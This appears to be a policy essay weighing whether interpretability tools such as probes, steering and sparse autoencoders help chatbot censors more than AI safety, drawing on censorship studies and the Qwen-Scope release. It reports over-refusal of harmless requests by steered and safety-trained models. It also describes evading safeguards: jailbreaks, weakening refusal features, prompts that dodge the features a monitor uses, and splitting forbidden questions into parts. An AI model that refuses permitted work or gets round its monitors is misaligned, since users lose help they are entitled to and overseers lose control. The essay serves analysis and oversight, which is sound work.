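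Turkey blocked all of Wikipedia in April 2017 because it couldn't block only the entries that accused it of sponsoring terrorist organisations, or get Wikipedia to remove them, according to Harvard Law School's *New Berkman Klein Center study examines global internet censorship*. People in Turkey lost access to 290,000 entries in Turkish. Internet Monitor's *The Uncertain Effects of HTTPS Adoption on Access to Information Worldwide* reports that elsewhere access improved in some cases and over-blocking occurred in others.

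Tools that block one subject inside a chatbot would give censors back the kind of precision they lost to encryption. If governments behaved as they did with Wikipedia, some that now hold back would start to censor, and others would block less.

### Small obstacles and sudden blocks

Most people don't try very hard to get round censorship. Stanford REAP's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* summarises a talk by Roberts, a political scientist who describes much Chinese censorship as friction, which makes forbidden information slower or more expensive to reach. Anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country, can get past China's national firewall. Few people bother, and fear is mostly not the reason. A summary of Roberts's book *Censored* explains that even a mild inconvenience puts people off when other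 information is plentiful. People try harder in a crisis. VPN downloads rose after the 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin, when people wanted news.

A sudden block can have the same effect. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied what happened when China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. In their sample of posts tagged with a location in mainland China, daily users fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The 53% who stayed needed a way round the firewall. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth in the iPhone download rankings overnight.

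The new VPN users could reach everything else that China blocked. Twitter sign-ups in China rose by more than 600% that day. Almost 80% of the first accounts these new Twitter users followed were about entertainment, the arts or sport, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages on forbidden subjects, including the killings of 1989, also rose, although the counts cover readers worldwide.

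Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. They expect it mainly when a block is sudden, people have no good substitute, and the authorities are unlikely to punish evasion. They suggest that China may have slowed Google down for years so that users would drift away before the block. Blocking Instagram still cut its use by almost half.

The argument about friction probably applies well to chatbots, although neither the work on friction nor the Instagram study covers them. Someone who asks about 1989 and gets a refusal has to decide whether the answer is worth the trouble of finding another model. A precise restriction also leaves the rest of the service working, so it gives people little reason to install a VPN. A crude filter that suddenly refused half of all history questions might have an effect like the Instagram block's and send students to foreign or open-weight models that also answer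 the forbidden questions. Precision would help the censor less in a crisis, because people would look elsewhere for news if a chatbot gave no information about an explosion.

### When China's censors could be selective

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) show how a government used a fairly precise tool. They downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could reach them, and later checked which had disappeared. They analysed 127,283 posts on 85 topics.

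The censors removed about 13% of posts overall. In three cases that involved protest or might have led to it, such as the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, they removed about 80%, whether a post supported the state or attacked it. On three policy topics, including the one-child policy, they removed only about 10%, again regardless of the post's side. They left up one post that mentioned Tiananmen and complained that the Communist Party had never kept its promise of democracy. Yet they heavily censored a rumour that the iodine in salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do with the government but had started a rush to buy salt.

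This selectivity took a lot of people. Individual websites employed up to 1,000 censors. After riots in Zengcheng, they had to tell posts about the riots from posts about the area's lychee harvest, and they usually finished within a day. King and colleagues thought at the time that no automated method could come close to the censors' accuracy.

This gives some support to both answers. A government that could pick out dangerous events tolerated a great deal of harsh criticism, but that ability may also be what allowed it to permit lively social media without losing control. King and colleagues speculate that the criticism was useful to the leadership because it showed which policies and officials were unpopular. Their data also miss posts that people were too afraid to write, so counting deletions understates the effect of censorship.

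Liu and colleagues' tests showed that the tolerance for criticism hasn't extended to chatbots. One possible reason is that users write social media posts, while a company's own chatbot writes the criticism and the company has to answer to the regulator for it.

The way the censors decided may transfer better. King and colleagues hypothesize that the censors only had to judge whether a post was about a particular event, not whether it might stir up a protest, which they would often have disagreed about. A probe that switches on steering or a refusal could apply that kind of rule without 1,000 readers, so the saving in labour might encourage new bans even if the censor didn't care about lost answers.

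In the 1990s, Lawrence Lessig raised a similar worry about filtering on the web. *What Things Regulate Speech* (Lessig, 1998) compared a narrow speech law with general filtering technology. In an interview on internet law with ILPN, Lessig called filtering "much worse, in a sense" than the Communications Decency Act, the American law against online indecency. Activists had promoted filtering as a way to resist that law. He thought business and government both wanted an internet that could sort people into zones. Filters looked like a private choice, unlike the law, which was blunt and unpopular.

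### Censors who want the damage, or don't mind it

Precision leads to more bans only if the censor cares about blocking answers it didn't mean to block. Turkey's block on Wikipedia suggests that some governments care very little, at least when they feel accused. China's regulator seems to care somewhat, since it reportedly lets a model refuse no more than 5% of permitted test questions. A company that sells a chatbot also has reason to care, because a customer who can't get help with a harmless question may go to a competitor. I therefore expect precision to add bans mainly where developers compete for users or a government wants a useful AI industry. Where the censor already blocks whatever it likes, I expect the main effect to be that fewer harmless answers are lost.

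Some censors may not want a clear line. Hobbs and Roberts cite a 2012 study by Stern and Hassid, which found that uncertainty about what is off limits can lead cautious journalists to censor themselves. A government that published an exact limit would lose this self-censorship, because people could write anything up to that limit.

With chatbots, vague rules probably affect developers more than users. A user risks little by asking a question and getting a refusal, unless someone is recording who asks what. A developer risks a penalty for every answer. Suppose a company thinks there is a 2% chance that the regulator will object to an answer. The fine would be 1,000, and the answer is worth 1 to the company. The expected fine is 20, so the company refuses. Even a perfect probe wouldn't change that decision, because the company already knows what the question is about but doesn't know whether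 the regulator forbids the answer. If a government keeps its rules vague, much of the over-blocking will therefore remain, however good the tools become.

However, officials can keep a public rule vague while giving companies precise orders in private. Zuckerman mentions a report by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) that the heads of Chinese web companies met censors every week to hear which keywords to block. Officials could likewise give AI companies a list of subjects for probes to detect, and journalists and users would still have to guess where the limits were.

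### What precision can and can't justify

The UN Human Rights Committee's test for restrictions on expression has four parts: legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality. A restriction must pass all four.

Precision helps most with proportionality, which requires the least intrusive measure that achieves the aim. If a developer can block the synthesis of a nerve agent without blocking toxicology, a filter that blocks both is no longer the least intrusive option. Better tools therefore make blunt restrictions harder to defend, even those with a good purpose. Similarly, the committee says a state may not ban a whole newspaper unless it contains material that the state may legitimately prohibit and can't separate from the rest.

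Censorship still needs a legitimate aim, however precise it is. The committee says a state may never use the permitted aims, such as national security, to silence advocacy of multi-party democracy or human rights, or stop a website from publishing material merely because the material criticises the government.

Turkey's block on Wikipedia was disproportionate because it covered the whole site. If Turkey had been able to block only the entries about terrorism, it could have met that objection, but it would still have had to show that those entries posed a specific threat. Hiding an accusation against the government isn't one of the permitted aims.

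The legality requirement may even become harder to satisfy. The committee requires a law to be public, clear enough for people to adjust their behaviour to it, and specific enough to limit the discretion of those who enforce it. A direction computed from labelled prompts is a list of numbers, from which users can't learn what the model may discuss. A secret list of subjects fails the requirement no matter how accurately a probe applies it. A state could come closer to meeting it by publishing the list with examples of permitted and forbidden questions, but it would then lose the self-censorship that comes from people not knowing what is forbidden.

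## Do the safety benefits outweigh the risk?

Human rights law forbids governments from hiding a massacre, however precise their tools are, but it doesn't settle whether researchers should develop and publish those tools. Several reviews describe interpretability as dual-use, meaning that people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends, though few discuss censorship at length.

### Who has raised the concern

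*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, mentions censorship only briefly, saying that fine-grained editing could remove private data or dangerous knowledge from a model but "could be misused for censorship". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists misuse of interpretability among the risks of general-purpose AI. Its examples are weakening the parts of a model responsible for a safety behaviour and censoring certain information. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) mentions invasions of privacy and stronger biases, but not censorship.

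Debates about whether to publish such research have often concerned dangers other than censorship. One worry, raised in the forum discussion *Why and when interpretability work is dangerous*, is that understanding models makes it easier to train more powerful ones. Ethics statements tend to consider people who attack a model's safeguards. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), for example, identifies no direct harm from its method of tracing how a model computes an answer, but mentions the indirect harm that someone might alter the safety mechanisms of an open-weight model.

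Ball and Hackemann make the fullest case that safety methods can serve censors, in a paper that won an award, according to LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026). But they write about data filtering, fine-tuning, hidden instructions and classifiers, and their overview of methods doesn't include steering or sparse autoencoders. Applying their concern to internal features takes an argument with four premises:

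1. Tools that read and change internal features give finer control over a model's answers than older methods do.
2. Governments and companies that want to censor can obtain these tools.
3. They would use them.
4. The extra harm would exceed the benefit to safety.

If all four are true, researchers should stop developing the tools, or at least stop publishing them.

The premise that steering gives finer control is only partly true. An operator can vary the strength of steering and apply it to some users and not others. But nobody has shown that steering separates closely related subjects better than fine-tuning does, and plain steering at full strength made small models refuse most ordinary requests.

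Access is easier to establish. A developer always has access to its own model's internals. Governments rarely build leading models, as Ball and Hackemann point out, but they can pass laws that require companies to restrict their models. The tools don't require a deep understanding of the model, which weakens the objection that few people have the skills for this work. An engineer can build a probe from labelled prompts alone, and companies have started to publish ready-made autoencoders.

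### Are censors using internal features?

The cases of political censorship that Ball and Hackemann document all involve older methods. In experiments, researchers have steered models towards refusing political questions. Anthropic and Google have put probes into working filters against weapons and cyberattacks, so a political filter of the same kind would be practical. It is hard to tell from outside whether any company runs one, because the company would have little reason to announce it, and users who see only the answers couldn't distinguish it from other restrictions.

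Alibaba, whose chatbots are subject to China's rules on AI content, has published tools that would make such a filter easier to build. Its Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), 14 sets of sparse autoencoders for seven open-weight models. These models include the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, from which Alibaba made two of the chat models that Frank found censoring political subjects.

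The team demonstrated the tools on problems that have little to do with politics. When a model answering in English slipped into Chinese, they stopped it by turning down a feature for Chinese. They also turned up a feature for classical Chinese to change the style of a story, and worked on toxic language and on models that repeat themselves endlessly.

The toxicity classifier shows that such a tool needs little labelling. For each feature, the researchers compared how often it was active in toxic texts and in clean ones. A feature active in 80% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones, for example, has a gap of 75 percentage points. They selected the few features with the largest gaps. The classifier flags a text if any of these features is active on any token. The best English versions scored above 0.90 on a measure that accounts for both missed toxic texts and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.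 With a tenth of the labelled examples, the classifiers kept about 99% of their performance across 13 languages.

A censor could follow the same steps with texts about a protest instead of toxic texts. But the resulting filter would work poorly for a rare subject. A score of 0.90 could mean that the classifier catches 90% of forbidden texts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On the earlier service, where 1,000 in a million prompts were forbidden, about 99% of the classifier's blocks would then be mistakes. Features the team selected in English also worked less well in more distant languages such as Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

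The team found another limit when it studied repetition. The features that were active when a model got stuck in a loop were also active when a user had asked it to repeat something. The researchers decided against training the model to suppress these features because that could have damaged the harmless behaviour. A censor could face the same problem if a feature for one massacre were also active in text the censor wanted to allow.

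The terms of use for *Qwen-Scope* acknowledge that interpretability research doesn't yet offer sufficient safeguards against misuse. They forbid interfering with a model's capabilities for non-scientific purposes or spreading harmful information that violates "public order, good morals, and socialist core values". Their examples are pornographic, violent, discriminatory and incendiary content. But "core socialist values" is also the standard in China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which cover political speech. On a broad reading, a user who weakened a refusal feature and published the model's account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown would break the terms.

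This wording may just be standard legal language for a Chinese company, and it isn't evidence that Alibaba uses the features to censor. But it offers little protection against censorship, because the terms apply to people who download the tools, and Alibaba keeps the final say on what they mean.

### What safety gains from the same tools

The best-documented benefit is that a probe greatly reduced the extra computing Anthropic's weapons filter needed. This makes it practical to check every conversation, which matters because a single missed request could be dangerous.

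Internal features may also help developers make refusals narrower. The Qwen team looked for features that seemed relevant to safety but that none of its safety training examples activated. The team had a language model write requests based on descriptions of these features and kept only the requests that activated the intended feature. It trained Qwen3-8B on several mixtures of data and tested it on harmful and harmless requests.

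| Safety training examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 ordinary | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 ordinary, 4,000 artificial without feature guidance | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 ordinary, 4,000 artificial with feature guidance | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 ordinary | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

All of the improvement came from fewer mistaken refusals. The model trained with feature guidance answered slightly more harmful requests than the one trained on 8,000 ordinary examples, but its refusal rate for harmless requests was 14 percentage points lower. Alibaba Cloud says the method makes training data about 15 times as efficient, which matches the ratio of 120,000 examples to 8,000.

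That figure warrants some caution because the 120,000 examples still produced a slightly better result. More data also didn't always reduce refusals. The model refused 43% of harmless requests when trained on a mixture with 40,000 ordinary examples, more than when trained on the mixture with 8,000. With only one training run per mixture, we can't tell how much of the difference between two mixtures is due to chance. Still, the result suggests that developers can reduce over-blocking without collecting far more data.

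Developers can also narrow a model's restrictions by removing its political refusals while keeping its safety refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues largely managed this with a large Qwen model, and they present it as a way to make models useful for neutral fact-checking. In the same paper, they suggest the reverse, suppressing all political discussion, for applications that need to avoid the subject.

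Some over-blocking will remain even if a filter recognises every subject perfectly, because the same question can come from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes checking who is asking. A classifier would assign each answer to a risk category, such as advanced virology, and the system would release it only to users with matching verified credentials, such as a post at a research institute. This would spare legitimate scientists many refusals. But a provider would have to know who its users are, and a government could use the same system to give party historians an account of 1989 that it withholds from everyone else.

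Many interpretability researchers hope their work will show when a model is deceiving people or pursuing a hidden aim. One way to check for this is to read the reasoning that some models write before they answer. That fails when the reasoning is missing, as it often was when Cyberey and Evans gave DeepSeek's distilled models politically sensitive prompts. A probe could still measure the model's activations, which are there whether or not the model writes down its reasoning.

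The evidence that probes can do this reliably is weaker. Casademunt and colleagues' probe wrongly flagged many of one censored model's true answers, and one probe in Gao's tests caught no malicious actions at the chosen threshold. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists two tasks as unsolved, monitoring running systems dependably and telling when a model deliberately does badly on a test. The Qwen team also leaves detecting deception and hidden objectives to future work.

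According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), people who know which features a monitor uses could write prompts that don't activate them. This would affect both safety monitors and political filters.

Interpretability could also help remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Anthropic argues that refusals and classifiers leave this knowledge in place, where a determined attacker might reach it, and that controlling what the model knows would be more robust. This possibility adds little to the case for interpretability tools at present, because filtering the training data has so far given more lasting results.

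### What censors would gain

The main objection to the dual-use argument is that censors already manage without interpretability tools. Ball and Hackemann report that some Chinese companies filter training data with lists of forbidden keywords, and that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training AI models. China's regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the party. A government can also ban foreign models.

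Existing methods can already restrict a great many answers without using internal features. The newer Qwen models often give the Chinese government's account without anyone steering them. The relevant harm is therefore only what the use of internal features would add, which could be to make censorship faster, cheaper, easier to reverse or easier to hide.

The speed of steering adds little, since a hidden instruction is even quicker to set up. Lower cost matters more. Probes cost far less to run than text classifiers, and for a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could determine whether a company checks all conversations or only some. Published autoencoders also save work. Alibaba Cloud says it trained its own on half a billion tokens sampled from the models' pretraining data, which few outsiders could obtain.

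A restriction that someone can switch off is better for users than a permanent one, at least if the government changes its mind. It also makes a company less likely to censor its model for everyone when only one country demands censorship. Ball and Hackemann suggest that companies may apply the strictest government's rules to everyone because fine-tuning a version for each region is expensive.

Suppose a company earns $3 million a year in a country that orders it to suppress a subject, and a separate version of its model for that country would cost $5 million a year. The company could leave the country or suppress the subject everywhere. If steering by country costs $100,000, it can stay in the market without changing other users' answers. This benefits users elsewhere if the company would otherwise have censored their answers too. If it would otherwise have left the country, steering brings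 a censored chatbot to a market that would have had none. A hidden instruction for each country would do much the same for even less money, so steering changes the outcome only where instructions work badly or are too likely to leak.

The most important thing steering would add to censorship is probably concealment. Ball and Hackemann cite journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had flagged the finished text. Anyone watching knew that something had been removed. Steering acts before the model has written anything, so no answer would appear and then vanish.

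Fine-tuning can hide a restriction just as well, unless the restriction is weak, temporary or aimed at particular users. Such restrictions are a serious possibility in a closed chatbot, but they matter less when a government censors openly and has already told everyone which chatbots they may use.

### Weighing the two

Censorship can tolerate more failures than safety can. Suppose a filter misses 5% of attempts to obtain instructions for a nerve agent, and a terrorist makes 20 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the filter misses only 1%, the chance falls to about 18%. A censor who stops 950 of 1,000 people from reading about a massacre has already achieved most of the aim, and stopping another 40 would add little.

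A censor can make good use of a tool that isn't reliable enough for safety, so publishing today's imperfect methods might help censors first. But censors already have imperfect methods that serve them well, while developers who want to prevent a catastrophe need more accurate ones, so better accuracy would probably help safety more than it would help most censors. The exception is a censor who has held back for fear of blocking too many harmless answers, because greater precision could encourage new bans.

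Stronger safeguards also have a drawback that accuracy figures don't measure. Some people value jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, as protection against censorship. Ball and Hackemann compare them with the VPNs that people use to get past national firewalls. A probe that caught disguised requests for weapons would be useful for safety, but a company could also train one to catch disguised questions about 1989. Users might still get around such probes by splitting a question into parts, whether they want to study history or make a weapon. Cyberey and Evans cite earlier work showing that people can assemble a forbidden answer from permitted ones.

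On present evidence, the safety benefits seem to outweigh the added risk of censorship, mainly because older methods, including cheaper filters, already give censors most of what they want. The size of the benefits is a weaker reason, since narrower refusals look achievable but reliable detection of deception is still a hope. The balance would shift if someone showed that steering can isolate one political subject much better than fine-tuning can, or if a company was found to be secretly steering its answers for particular users.

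The comparison also depends on whose interests are being weighed. Users in democracies get most of the protection against weapons and face little of the censorship. A small increase in the censor's abilities may matter more than a small reduction in the risk of a distant attack to people in a country where the only legal chatbots give government-approved answers.

### Publish or hold back?

Cyberey and Evans acknowledge that a dissident could use their method to reach censored information and a criminal could use it to write phishing messages. They still favour publication because they believe more understanding is beneficial on balance. They also want the knowledge in the open literature so that companies and governments aren't the only ones who have it. People who lack the resources to train an uncensored model can use the method to weaken an existing model's restrictions.

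The first of these reasons is a statement of belief, with no comparison of the benefits and harms to support it. The second is more persuasive, because a large AI company can study its own models whether or not academics publish. If academics stopped, the company would lose some useful ideas, but journalists, dissidents and independent researchers would lose nearly all of their knowledge of how the company's restrictions work.

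Publication does help some censors, however. A small company or a government agency without its own research team can copy a published method, and open code saves it weeks of work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* reports that some researchers recommend publishing selectively and focusing on less risky subjects, mainly to avoid speeding up AI development. *Understanding AI from the Inside* advises researchers to withhold detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour when the potential harm warrants it, but doesn't treat dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability research as such.

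The same review recommends that researchers who find a weakness in a deployed model work with its developer to fix it before they publish. This makes sense when the weakness lets users get past a refusal to explain nerve agents. But with political censorship, a researcher who first told the developer how to recover the facts about 1989 would be helping the developer to hide them better. The recommendation depends on the developer's restriction protecting the public, which is the point in dispute.

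Researchers could therefore decide case by case what to withhold. The general methods for probes and steering are already public, so withholding further descriptions would achieve little. A direction computed for one model is mostly useless in another, so publishing it helps a censor only with the original model. Lists of sensitive prompts are more reusable, although China's regulator already has companies compile much longer ones. The case for secrecy is strongest for detailed instructions on disabling refusals about weapons, because a reader could use them to do serious harm and the public gains little from them.

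Ethics statements could help with these decisions, but Ball and Hackemann report that most statements at a major AI conference in 2020 were superficial and emphasised benefits over harms. They add that the guidelines for the 2026 conference that accepted their paper let authors use a standard sentence when the implications are well established. The statements would be more useful if authors identified who could misuse the method and what it would give those people that they don't already have.

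### Restraints and whom they bind

Withholding secrets is only one way to limit misuse. The table compares four restraints on censorship by how far each reaches.

| Restraint | Whom it binds | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding features from customers | Users of that company's service | The company itself, and anyone able to train an autoencoder |
| Publishing the rules on what a model restricts | Companies that promise to publish them or must do so by law | Companies that follow secret government orders |
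| Outside audits | Companies that admit auditors or must do so by law | Companies whose own government wants the censorship |
| Publishing the model's parameters | The developer, for the published version only | The developer's own online service |

Before Goodfire released Ember, a tool for controlling models through their features, it removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered users' inputs and the models' outputs. Safety researchers could ask for access to the removed features, and the company would assess each request.

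This makes it harder for a customer to turn up a feature for malicious behaviour. It would do less to prevent censorship, because a censor would want to turn down features for ordinary things such as protests or elections, and the list doesn't mention political subjects. Goodfire could withhold those features too, but then historians and people studying political bias would have to ask for permission. The company would also decide which political subjects its customers may examine.

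If the rules were public, users could see what a model is supposed to restrict. A useful rule would specify the subject, the kind of answer affected, the countries where it applies and the authority that ordered it. Ball and Hackemann want companies to release their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They note that the EU's AI Act already requires providers to disclose training methods and data to the authorities, and suggest extending this requirement.

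A disclosure rule limited to training would miss steering, which an operator can apply to a finished model. Auditors would also need to know which directions and probes the service uses, at what strength and for which users. They could then send the same questions through the live service with the steering on and off. But the operator might show them a version that ordinary users don't get, so they would also have to test from ordinary accounts in different countries.

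In some democracies, the law restrains private companies less than one might expect. Ball and Hackemann think the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a chatbot to censor, but might partly protect a company that manipulates its own model's answers. In an authoritarian state, the government may be the one giving the order. For such cases, they propose standard tests for suppressed information and political bias that outsiders can run without the company's help. Existing tests mostly cover one country or a narrow range of subjects. Broader tests would more easily catch a restriction that applies to everyone than one aimed at a few journalists.

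Publishing a model's parameters gives outsiders the most power, because they can look for the restriction themselves and often remove it. The autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope* could help them study Alibaba's models, whatever the company intended. But anyone who can remove a political refusal from an open-weight model can try the same on its refusal to help with weapons, and the developer can't take the model back. If a model has dangerous abilities, it would be safer to keep the parameters private and give auditors access to the internals, provided the auditors don't answer to the government whose restrictions they are checking.

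Users also need access to other models. Ball and Hackemann argue that even complete information about a model's restrictions helps users little if they have no alternative, and they want to preserve competition between companies and countries. A user who learns that one chatbot hides a subject can then ask another. Where the government blocks foreign services, the alternative may be an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded and can run offline.
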